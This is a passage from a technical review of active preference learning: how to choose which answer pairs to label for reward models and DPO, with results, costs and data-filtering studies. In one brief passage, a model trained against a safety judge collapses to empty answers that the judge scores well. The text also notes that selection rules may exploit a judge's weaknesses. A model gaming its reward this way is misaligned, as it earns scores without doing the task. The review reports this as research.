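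Kirsch and colleagues proposed scoring the batch as a whole by the information that all its labels would provide together. Their algorithm builds the batch one example at a time, and they proved that the result has at least 63% of the information in the best possible batch. Calculating the joint score requires considering every combination of labels. Ten comparisons have 1,024 combinations, but 320 have about 10⁹⁶, so large batches need further approximation. Noise can also cause the joint score to select the same point twice, as in an example from *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025), because the score doesn't separate noise from model uncertainty well enough.

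Melo and colleagues took a cheaper approach and added a reward for variety:

$$\text{score} = \text{gain} + \beta \times \text{novelty of the prompt}$$

Novelty is high when a prompt's features are far from those of other prompts in the pool, and it falls each time the algorithm selects a prompt nearby. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. As the batch fills up, the algorithm only has to update the novelty term, which takes little more than counting neighbours. With this method, almost every batch contained only distinct prompts, compared with about 70% distinct prompts for BALD. However, nonsensical prompts can also look novel if their features are scattered widely enough.

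### Labelling until the order is clear

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that optimal design reduces the wrong uncertainty. A reward model ranks two answers correctly as long as the estimated difference between their scores has the right sign. Suppose the estimate is 3, give or take 2, for one pair and 0.2, give or take 0.6, for another. Rules that reduce the widest uncertainty would pick the first pair, although its true difference is almost certainly positive. The second estimate is more precise, but its range includes zero, so either answer could have the higher score.

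Their design objective divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its true score difference:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{z}\ \frac{\sqrt{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1} z}}{|z^\top \theta^*|}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of labels that goes to each comparison, $H_\lambda$ is the resulting information matrix per label, and $\theta^*$ is the list of true feature weights. The numerator measures how uncertain a pair's estimated score difference would be, and the denominator is the true difference. Without the denominator, the objective would be close to G-optimality. The best design minimizes the largest of these ratios, and the number of labels needed grows with the square of that ratio. If each pair's order has to be determined separately, a pair with a true difference of 0.1 needs about 80 times as many labels as one with a difference of 1.

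Nobody knows the true weights in advance, so the algorithm estimates them in rounds. After a warm-up based on G-optimality, each round computes a new design from the latest estimate, collects labels and drops every comparison whose estimated difference is clearly large enough. The required precision doubles each round, and the rounds end when no comparisons are left. The algorithm then collects fresh labels for all the comparisons chosen in these rounds and fits the final reward model only to those. The proof only holds if the choice of comparisons did not depend on the labels used in the final fit, so the algorithm has to collect most of the labels twice.

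With high probability, the method produces a final reward model that ranks the two answers correctly in every comparison in the pool. The number of labels required depends mainly on the square of the best achievable ratio, plus terms for the warm-up and for keeping the estimates reliable. Earlier guarantees covered the worst case, so they were the same for easy and hard pools. Zhao and Jun also proved a minimum number of labels that any equally reliable method needs. If no true score difference exceeds 3, the main term is within a factor of about 2.8 of this minimum, leaving aside constants and logarithms. If differences go up to 5, the factor is about 19.

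They also propose a much simpler greedy rule, which always labels the comparison with the largest

$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = D(z) - |z^\top \hat\theta|$$

where $D(z)$ is the margin of error and $z^\top\hat\theta$ is the estimated score difference. In the example above, the first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the second goes to the labellers. The rule combines the concern of optimal design for wide margins of error with the preference of uncertainty sampling for small estimated differences.

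To show the greedy rule's advantage, Zhao and Jun constructed a case with $d$ comparisons that each test a separate feature. The true difference is 1 in all but one of them, where it is a small $\epsilon$. A rule based only on the margin of error keeps choosing all the comparisons equally often and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is roughly 10,000 labels against 200, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The case suits the greedy rule unusually well because only one comparison is hard. If all 100 were equally close, both rules would need about the same number of labels.

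The main experiment used stored human labels from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and added 50 labels each round. The reward model was a weighted sum of features from a fixed 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out labels more accurately than random choice, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and two other rules. D-optimal design did well early but then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

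In a second test, the trained reward models picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at three label budgets, but its lead over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Each lead is a percentage of the alternative's improvement over picking an answer at random, which can make small differences look large. If an alternative raises the judge's score by 0.5 and the greedy rule raises it by 0.6, the reported lead is 20%.

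Zhao and Jun tested the method with the guarantee only on synthetic data, which had 15 features and 100 comparisons, 60 of them easy and 40 close. At about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, the method had settled more comparisons than any alternative. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the rest because it concentrated on the close comparisons, which all shared one direction in the feature space, and learned little about the others. But 10,000 labels is an average of 100 per comparison, whereas preference datasets usually have one or a few. Zhao and Jun also had to simplify the method. Its formal warm-up would take more than 3 million labels even on this small problem, so they used 75. The guarantee therefore supports the form of the objective more than any particular saving in labels.

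The objective also treats all ranking mistakes as equally bad. Most of the labels go to nearly tied pairs, where choosing the wrong answer does the least harm.

### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees from optimal design, including those of Zhao and Jun, require the true score to be a weighted sum of features that stay fixed during training. Developers usually train the whole reward model, so the features change with every update. The formulas can then serve as local approximations, but Liu and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have not fully studied how good the approximations are.

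The labels must also follow the assumed formula, usually Bradley-Terry, with a single set of weights for everyone. That assumption fails when people want different things, which can affect both what values the model learns and how quickly it learns them. Zhao and Jun's guarantee also assumes there are no exact ties, because no number of labels can establish which of two equally good answers is better.

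Information gain and Thompson sampling depend on the ensemble representing the reward model's uncertainty realistically. BatchBALD's 63% guarantee, for example, covers only the information score of a batch. If the ensemble is overconfident, a batch can score close to the maximum and still improve the reward model little.

Zhao and Jun leave open how much a reward model that ranks the whole pool correctly would improve the language model trained with it.

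## Do picked comparisons save labels over random ones?

Trials that tested picked comparisons against random ones have had very different results. In one, picked comparisons did as well as random ones with a tenth of the labels, while in another, random ones usually did better. Much of the difference comes from who supplied the labels, how many answers the algorithm could choose from, and what the researchers trained on the labels.

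### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues ran an early trial in their 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games. Their method drew ten times as many pairs of video clips as it needed, used three reward models to predict which clip in each pair a labeller would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For the trial, they replaced this step with a random draw. A program supplied the labels by always choosing the clip that had earned more reward in the simulator. They used 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

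Picking comparisons did worse than choosing them at random on some tasks. The team plotted a learning curve for every task but did not name the tasks where picking did worse, and they called their selection rule a crude approximation. Contractors labelled comparisons in the main experiments, but those experiments had no random baseline, so they can't show whether picking helped.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with a simulated running robot. Scripted teachers, programs with fixed goals, supplied the labels. The selection rule considered ten candidate pairs for every one it kept and chose those with the most uncertain outcome. Over five runs, it stayed slightly ahead of random choice. Clip length mattered more. With 300 labels per teacher, clips of 50 time steps eventually gave better results than clips of 35 steps or a single step. Christiano and colleagues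 had also found that the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips. Adikari and colleagues kept random choice as their default because it gave most of the benefit without the extra computation.

### Stored human labels

Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving made the first attempt with language models in 2022. They tried BALD, the information-gain rule, on human preference data and found no benefit over random choice. Melo and colleagues repeated the test with the human labels for Reddit summaries and got the same result.

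They blame both poor estimates of the reward model's uncertainty and repeated prompts in BALD's batches. The pool held almost 93,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 different prompts, so each prompt appeared between six and seven times on average.

Their own method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for novel prompts when picking comparisons. Over five runs, it predicted held-out Reddit labels as well as random choice did with 33% fewer labels, so random choice needed 1.5 times as many. Stiennon and colleagues, using labels from the same project, found that each doubling of labels raised accuracy by 1.1 points. At that rate, 1.5 times as many labels would raise accuracy by about 0.6 points.

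In a second test, on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, BAL-PM needed 68% fewer labels than random choice. All the training labels still came from Reddit, so the 68% measures how well the reward model carried over to a different kind of text, rather than the saving on a second labelling project. BALD also beat random choice on this test, although BAL-PM pulled ahead of it as the data grew.

Random choice was at a disadvantage in this pool because it often drew comparisons from prompts it had already used. If every prompt had the same number of comparisons, about a third of the prompts would still have no label after 14,000 random draws. Drawing at random but taking only one comparison per prompt would avoid this with almost no extra work, so it would be a stronger baseline. It would probably still do worse than picking comparisons, because Melo and colleagues found that both information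 gain and novelty contributed to their result.

The label saving on Reddit stayed between 31% and 33% when the reward model was built on a language model with 70 or 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. None of these reward models was then used to train a language model.

### A hundred answers to each prompt

Dwaracherla and colleagues report the largest saving. Their algorithm could pair any two of 100 answers to each prompt, all written by Gemini Nano, a small language model. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the labeller and provided 32 labels per round. The random baseline paired two ordinary answers from Gemini Nano.

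To measure progress, the team used the trained reward model to pick the best of 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts. The simulated labeller then compared each pick with a single answer from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling, which pairs answers that each have a chance of being the best, needed about a tenth as many labels to match 30,000 random comparisons. The percentage saving appeared to grow with the amount of data. A rule that favoured high-scoring answers without estimating uncertainty did much worse.

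This test favors picked comparisons because it depends on recognizing the very best answers, and only about 2% of random pairs include an answer from the top 1%. A reward model trained on random pairs learns mostly about ordinary answers, but the test uses it to choose between exceptional ones.

The labels were noisy enough that the simulated labeller would give the same comparison the same label twice only 62% of the time. But this noise followed exactly the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward models assumed, and human disagreement may not. The same simulator also judged the final answers.

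The training procedure may have exaggerated how many labels picked comparisons save. Each update used only the latest 3,200 labels, so a reward model with 30,000 random labels never trained on all of them together. That could have made extra random labels less useful at large budgets.

### Picking comparisons for DPO

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) tested choosing which comparisons to label directly on language models trained with DPO. A model with 774 million parameters completed film reviews in a positive tone, and one with 805 million summarized Reddit posts. In each round, the current model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 review prompts or 2,048 Reddit prompts, a selection rule picked 128 of these pairs, and GPT-4 labelled them. Training then started again from the original model with all the labels collected so far.

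Muldrew and colleagues' rule picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, the score that DPO derives from how much more probable an answer has become during training. These are the pairs whose outcome the model predicts most confidently, so the rule does the opposite of uncertainty sampling. They wanted to find confident mistakes, because correcting them changes the model most. A two-stage version first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, where the model is least certain what to write.

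The win rates in the table are averages over nine runs, with standard errors of about one point or less. GPT-4 judged the film reviews against the original model's and the summaries against ones written by people.

| Task | Labels | Random | Reward difference | Entropy, then reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
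| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

On film reviews, the two-stage rule did slightly better than random choice with a third fewer labels (512 versus 768). As the number of labels grew, the simpler rule's lead over random choice fell from six points to two on film reviews but rose from one point to four on summaries. Picking comparisons made no clear difference in the first round, when the model had not yet learned anything about GPT-4's preferences.

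The rule from Muldrew and colleagues did not work for every model. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) compared it with random choice and with its own new rule. In each round, a language model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 3,000 pairs, and each rule picked 50. Reward models trained on human labels supplied the labels and judged the results. The Muldrew rule did well on Gemma 2B but worse than random choice on Llama 2 7B. Lin and colleagues suggest that early in training, the model often ranks pairs with a large reward difference wrongly, but later these are usually easy pairs that it already ranks correctly.

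Their own rule picks the pair with the highest

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{(g_A - g_B)^\top V^{-1} (g_A - g_B)}$$

Here $g_A$ is the gradient of answer A's implicit reward, which describes how to change the model's parameters to raise that reward, and $g_B$ is the same for answer B. The matrix $V$ adds up the gradient differences of all the pairs picked so far. A pair scores highly if its label would change the model in a direction that earlier labels have not covered. This is close to greedy D-optimal design, but it uses gradients from the model in training instead of fixed features. Each gradient contains a very large number of values, even when training changes only a small set of added parameters, so Lin and colleagues compress each one to 8,192 numbers. They also scale the gradients to equal magnitude, because otherwise the length of the answers would influence which pairs are picked.

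Models trained on these picks earned higher average rewards than models trained on random pairs, on both Reddit summaries and questions from WebGPT. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because reward scores have no natural scale and the test used only 100 prompts per task. In one setting, the methods performed almost equally well. Lin and colleagues add that selection methods tend to differ less with larger models and noisier data.

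In one experiment, different models also needed different comparisons. Two versions of Gemma 2B, first trained on separate sets of instruction data, were each trained on the same three preference datasets. The dataset that gave one version its best win rate gave the other its worst. Comparisons picked for one model may therefore work poorly for its successor, which matters if a developer wants to reuse the labels.

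### A broad test that favours random choice

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh and colleagues tested the two-stage rule much more widely. They used DPO to train Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Six AI judges supplied the labels: the small DeBERTa reward model, the stronger Skywork-Reward-V2, a safety reward model called Beaver and three sizes of GPT-5. Each judge also compared the trained models with their starting versions. The settings imply about 10,000 labelled comparisons per run (625 steps of 64 comparisons, with each comparison used in four updates).

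The results cover 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs for each method. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of those combinations.

| Judge | Combinations | Random ahead | Picking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 (three sizes) | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With the GPT-5 judges, random choice beat picking every time, by 3 to 19 points. When Qwen2.5 7B was trained to follow instructions, the models trained on random pairs beat their starting version 53% to 58% of the time, while those trained on picked pairs hardly improved, winning 49% to 52% of the time.

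Many of the other large gaps reflect a collapse in accuracy on general benchmarks. In eight combinations, at least one of the two methods lowered the model's accuracy by more than five points on average. Random choice led in 15 of the other 19 combinations, and picking led in four, by at most two points. Individual gaps are often within the noise of three runs, but the overall pattern suggests that this rule did slightly worse than random choice.

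In one run with Gemma 2B and the Beaver judge, the model collapsed completely. The average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero within 500 steps, while the win rate rose above 70%. Beaver is a safety model, so it presumably scored empty answers well because they contain nothing harmful.

Picking comparisons seemed to protect Gemma 2B's benchmark accuracy on the harmlessness task. With Beaver as the judge, the model lost 9.6 points with random pairs and none with picked ones. With DeBERTa, it lost 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with picked ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that picking may reduce variance when training is fragile. But the protection was not reliable. When Gemma was trained to follow instructions using Skywork's labels, it lost more than nine points with both random and picked pairs. Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the same task with DeBERTa's labels, lost nine points with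 picked pairs and gained one with random pairs.

Losses averaged more than nine points in six combinations with random choice and three with picking. The large spread between runs suggests that each average reflects one or two collapsed runs out of three, which is too little evidence to conclude that picking makes training safer.

The study tested only one selection method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters, and used AI judges instead of people throughout. Oh and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for models with 70 billion parameters or more, for other selection methods, or for tasks such as programming.

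### Why the results differ

Oh and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. Random draws from a model's own answers already have plenty of variety, and modern models need so little steering that careful selection adds little.

The first explanation is incomplete, because a single model also wrote all the answers in the experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, where picking saved the most labels. In that experiment, though, the algorithm chose from 100 answers per prompt, and the final test depended on finding the best of 100. A large choice of answers doesn't guarantee a gain, since the infomax rule had the same 100 answers and fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

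The second explanation has more support when the picked comparisons are used directly for DPO. Muldrew and colleagues found gains with models of under a billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues saw smaller differences with larger models. The evidence from reward models goes against it, since BAL-PM saved about as many labels with a 140-billion-parameter base model as with a 7-billion one. This may be because only small networks on top of the base model learned from the labels. Those networks started with no information about people's preferences, whatever the base model had already learned.

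The choice of rule probably matters at least as much. Oh and colleagues describe their rule as uncertainty-based, but its second stage picks the pairs the model is most confident about. Lin and colleagues had already found that picking by reward difference could do worse than random choice, and if their explanation is right, the problem should get worse as training continues. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, while the runs in the later study used thousands. The null result is therefore good evidence against Oh and colleagues' rule at larger label counts, but weaker evidence against rules that select for model uncertainty or variety.

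The results also depended on what the researchers measured. The gains with stored human labels, including the small ones that Zhao and Jun found, were in reward models. In the DPO trials, an AI judge both supplied the labels and assessed the result, so a selection rule could look good by exploiting the judge's weaknesses faster. None of the language-model trials described here had people label newly picked comparisons, so the evidence that picking comparisons saves human labels comes from replayed human choices and simulations.

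### What picking costs

Most rules need at least two answers to score a candidate, and the algorithm discards most candidates. Muldrew and colleagues generated 16 pairs of answers for each label in the Reddit task. The entropy stage also needed eight sample answers for each of 8,192 prompts, or more than 500 answers per label. They therefore recommend the simpler rule, which gave most of the benefit.

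Dwaracherla and colleagues' algorithm needed about 3,000 labels instead of 30,000, but it chose from 100 answers per prompt, so it used 300,000 answers instead of 60,000. If human labels cost 50 cents each, the $13,500 saved would easily pay for the extra answers from a small model. If a cheap AI judge supplied the labels, the saving might not cover those answers.

Scoring candidates takes extra computing time. The gradient rule needs a backward pass through the language model for every candidate, whereas BAL-PM can reuse stored features. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, one cycle of picking and training took 181 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 9 seconds for random choice, which is where their 20.2-fold overhead comes from. If the processor rents for 4 dollars an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, or 0.3 cents per label in a batch of 64. That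 is trivial compared with the price of a human label. The overhead matters mainly because the rule brought no saving to offset it.

Picking pays for itself if the extra cost per picked label, $s$, satisfies

$$s < c\left(\frac{N_{\text{random}}}{N_{\text{picked}}} - 1\right)$$

where $c$ is the price of a label and the two $N$s are the numbers of labels needed for the same result. With BAL-PM's saving of 33% and human labels at 50 cents, a developer could spend up to about 25 cents on picking each comparison. With AI labels at 5 cents, the limit is 2.5 cents. A tenfold saving would raise the two limits to $4.50 and 45 cents.

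Labels can be much cheaper than this when the task is easy. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels on short clips would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari game cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

When labels cost almost nothing, it makes more sense to save computation. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe DOTA, a method that picks prompts before the model has answered most of them. DOTA uses the probabilities the model gives to two answers to estimate how much training on that comparison would change the model, then uses these estimates to decide which prompts to answer next. A reward model labels the answers. On three models with up to 8 billion parameters, DOTA cut computation about threefold without reducing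 average performance on 13 tasks. It did so by generating fewer answers and training on fewer comparisons, not by reducing spending on human labellers. The threefold saving is relative to using the whole pool, and training on a random third of the prompts would save about as much computation.

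## Should the two answers be close in quality or far apart?

A label is most informative when it is hardest to predict, which is a reason to have people compare answers that are close in quality. But some of the largest gains in training language models have come from pairs with a wide quality gap, where the better answer is fairly obvious in advance.

### Two weak answers can improve a stronger model

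Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference between two answers (the delta) matters more than how good either answer is. On this view, a model can learn from a pair even if both answers are worse than what it already writes. Imitating the better answer would make the model worse, but training it to prefer that answer to the other gives it a direction in which to improve.

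The first test of this used something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, used 5.9 on average. After learning to imitate answers with three headings, it used 4.4. But when DPO trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers brought the average down to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings gave an average of 6.1. DPO pushed the model in the direction of the difference, far beyond any example. That helps when the answers differ in quality, but the same could happen with a difference that nobody meant to teach.

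A larger test used the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models. In that recipe, strong models answer 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took all the answers from two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They always counted the 3B model's answer as the better one, so they needed no labeller. DPO on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the preferred answers, averages only 57.5.

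To test how wide the gap should be, they paired seven Qwen models of different sizes in all 21 combinations and had GPT-4o score samples of their answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap in score grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Once the winning answers were as good as those of the model being trained, their quality made little further difference. Two combinations, both pairing the largest Qwen model with another strong one, made the trained model worse. In those two cases, DPO lowered the probability of the winning answers as well as the losing ones. They suspect that this does the most harm when both answers are much better than the model's own.

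They also proved a version of the hypothesis for simple linear classifiers. A student classifier learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and the correct weights, so that 1 means perfect accuracy and 0 means guessing. In a problem with enough dimensions, suitable training very probably improves the student if

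$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \times \text{overlap}$$

Here $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ belong to the stronger and weaker teachers, and $\alpha_0$ belongs to the student. The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the direction of the student's errors. It is usually close to zero when there are many dimensions.

Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the two teachers are right 67% and 60% of the time, which correspond to $\alpha$ values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student can improve even though both teachers are less accurate. For a student that is right 90% of the time, the left side is 0.02, so the same gap helps a better student less. Language models that learned from similar text may share many errors, which would make the overlap larger than in the proof's typical case.

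### Picking wide gaps on purpose

Melikidze and colleagues built this idea into ActiveUltraFeedback, their active selection system. Thirty open models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicts a score and a range of plausible scores for each answer. A selection rule picks one pair of answers, and an AI judge, Qwen 3 235B, scores both for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the higher average score is labeled as preferred. After each batch of 64 prompts, the networks train on all the labels collected so far.

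The small networks are built on a Skywork reward model already trained on millions of comparisons. In a specialist field without such a model, the predictions would probably be worse and the savings smaller.

Two new rules look for wide gaps. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a score for each answer at random from its plausible range and takes the answer with the highest draw. It then draws again and takes the answer with the lowest. DeltaUCB uses no random draws. It picks the pair whose gap could be largest, given the uncertainty:

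$$(A, B) = \arg\max\,\big[(r_A + w\sigma_A) - (r_B - w\sigma_B)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the predicted score, $\sigma$ is the disagreement among the networks, and $w$ sets the width of the range.

Suppose the predicted scores of four answers are 3 ± 0.5 for A, 2.8 ± 0.5 for B, 0 ± 2 for C and −2 ± 0.3 for D. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, because only those two could be the best. InfoMax compares C with D, because it looks for the pair where it is most uncertain how likely one answer is to beat the other. DeltaUCB compares A with D, and DRTS nearly always compares A or B with D.

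The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO on the pairs from each rule, and separately trained a reward model on them. The table shows the judge's average scores for the winning and losing answers, and the gains on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. The DeltaQwen rule always picks a large Qwen 3 model's answer over a small one's, without a labeller.

| Selection rule | Winner's score | Loser's score | Mean gain after DPO | Reward model gain on RewardBench 2 |
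|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 | 3.2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson | 4.9 | 4.6 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.5 | 2.9 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

After DPO, the three rules that chose pairs with wide quality gaps produced more than twice the gain of random choice. Double Thompson sampling found excellent answers but paired them with others almost as good, and it did worse than random choice. Pairing the best of the 30 answers with the worst gave the widest gap, 3.3 points, but its gain of 0.111 was smaller than the gain DeltaQwen achieved with half that gap.

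This fits the levelling-off that Geng and colleagues saw, but their threshold of 0.55 doesn't apply to ActiveUltraFeedback, where random pairs differ by about one point yet produced far smaller gains than pairs with wider gaps. The two projects used different judges, and one averaged the gap between two fixed models while the other averaged the gap between each pair's winner and loser.

Much of the improvement comes from a single benchmark:

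| Benchmark | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB | DeltaQwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.024 | +0.055 | +0.040 | +0.055 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | +0.028 | +0.050 | +0.025 | +0.047 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +0.056 | +0.143 | +0.137 | +0.130 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (AI judge compares answers) | +0.077 | +0.259 | +0.281 | +0.316 |

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 57% of DRTS's lead over random pairs, and TruthfulQA for another 27%. Without AlpacaEval 2, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for DeltaQwen and 0.036 for random pairs. Wide gaps still help, but DRTS's lead over random pairs shrinks from 0.081 to 0.047, and DeltaQwen no longer comes first.

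How many labels this saves also depends on what they are used for. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen with DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs chosen this way to match a complete dataset collected without active selection.

Even that smaller benefit for reward models is uncertain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gain on RewardBench 2 was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 for random pairs. On three other sets of prompts, the two rules scored from 0.012 below random selection to 0.040 above it. The DPO gains held up better across the five seeds, at 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB.

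The advantage also shrinks with other training algorithms. IPO and SimPO train a language model directly on comparisons, as DPO does, but with different loss functions. DRTS's lead over random pairs fell from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO, and the SimPO lead is no larger than the typical variation between training runs. Random pairs with SimPO gained 0.166, more than any selection rule gained with DPO, but this required a large dataset. Again, most of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2. A developer with plenty of cheap labels might therefore do better to try another algorithm before building a system to pick pairs.

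### What the filters mean by "difficult"

Several studies test which pairs to keep from preference data that is already labeled, and so also test which gaps in quality between the two answers are useful. Their results conflict, partly because they measure difficulty differently.

Deng and colleagues measured each gap in two ways. One was the difference between the scores a separate reward model gave the two answers. The other was the difference in DPO's implicit reward, calculated with a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. A negative gap means the answer the labeller rejected scored higher. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs from each group and used GPT-4 to judge the results. The table gives win rates in percent.

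| Pairs kept | Reddit summaries (human labels) | Dialogue (human labels) | UltraFeedback (AI labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47 | 84 | 83 |
| Widest gap, reward model | 66 | 82 | 91 |
| Gap near zero, reward model | 42 | 77 | 73 |
| Widest gap, implicit reward | 31 | 92 | 90 |
| Gap near zero, implicit reward | 43 | 81 | 77 |
| Most negative gap, implicit reward | 20 | 32 | 37 |
| Wide gap by both measures | 83 | 90 | 92 |
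| Full dataset | 37 | 92 | 81 |

Pairs with a gap near zero did worse than random pairs in every case. Choosing pairs with a wide gap by only one measure was also unreliable, since each measure did worse than random choice on one of the datasets with human labels. The two measures correlated only weakly, so a pair with a wide gap by one often had a small or even reversed gap by the other. Requiring a wide gap by both measures worked well on all three datasets.

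They attribute this to random errors in the labels, which make answers look closer in quality than they are and so shrink the fitted score differences towards zero. Errors rarely reverse the label on a pair with a wide gap in quality, so keeping those pairs counteracts the shrinkage.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, offer a different explanation: some pairs are too hard for the model. They trained copies of the model on half of the data, measured the loss on the other half, and treated the pairs with the highest loss as the hardest. Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5% to 28.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The baseline was the full dataset, not a random half. The filtered data also tended to favour longer answers, and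 with the benchmark's correction for length, the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points.

Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset and found that it didn't help, which suggests that most of those pairs were not mislabelled. Larger models could also learn from more of the hard pairs. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. A filter chosen for a small model could therefore discard pairs that a larger one would learn from.

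Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, give the opposite advice. In DPO, the size of the update from a pair is proportional to

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the implicit reward gap in favour of the labelled winner. The weight is 0.5 when the gap is zero and 0.05 when it is 3. They therefore keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Negative gaps count as smaller than zero, so the pairs on which the scoring model disagrees with the label come first.

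Their reward models, built on Gemma 2 2B, were 1.3 to 4.0 points more accurate on four datasets when trained on these pairs than on a random 10%. The gain was 2.5 points on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the only one of the four labelled by humans; the other three had synthetic labels. Models trained with DPO on their pairs also scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on random pairs.

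These findings contradict those of the other two teams. Gao and colleagues use a loss that rises as the implicit reward gap falls, so by their measure Qi and colleagues keep the kind of pair that should be discarded. On all three datasets that Deng and colleagues tested, training on the pairs with the most negative implicit gaps gave far worse results than training on random pairs.

The scoring models may explain part of the conflict. Qi and colleagues scored the pairs with a finished model that had already had extensive preference training, whereas the other teams used models trained only on parts of the same dataset. A pair that is hard for one kind of model may be easy for the other. The cut-off also matters. On the dataset of human preferences, a reward model trained on the 5% of pairs with the smallest gaps reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the smallest 10%. Lack of data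 is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy, since 5% of that dataset is still about 19,000 comparisons. The pairs with the very smallest gaps probably include many that harm training, as the other teams found.

For DPO, the evidence favours wide gaps. In a test with 10% of UltraFeedback and two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, Deng and colleagues' wide-gap pairs beat random pairs by about 7 points on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. Qi and colleagues' small-gap pairs led by 0.9 points on the same dataset and benchmark, with a different starting model.

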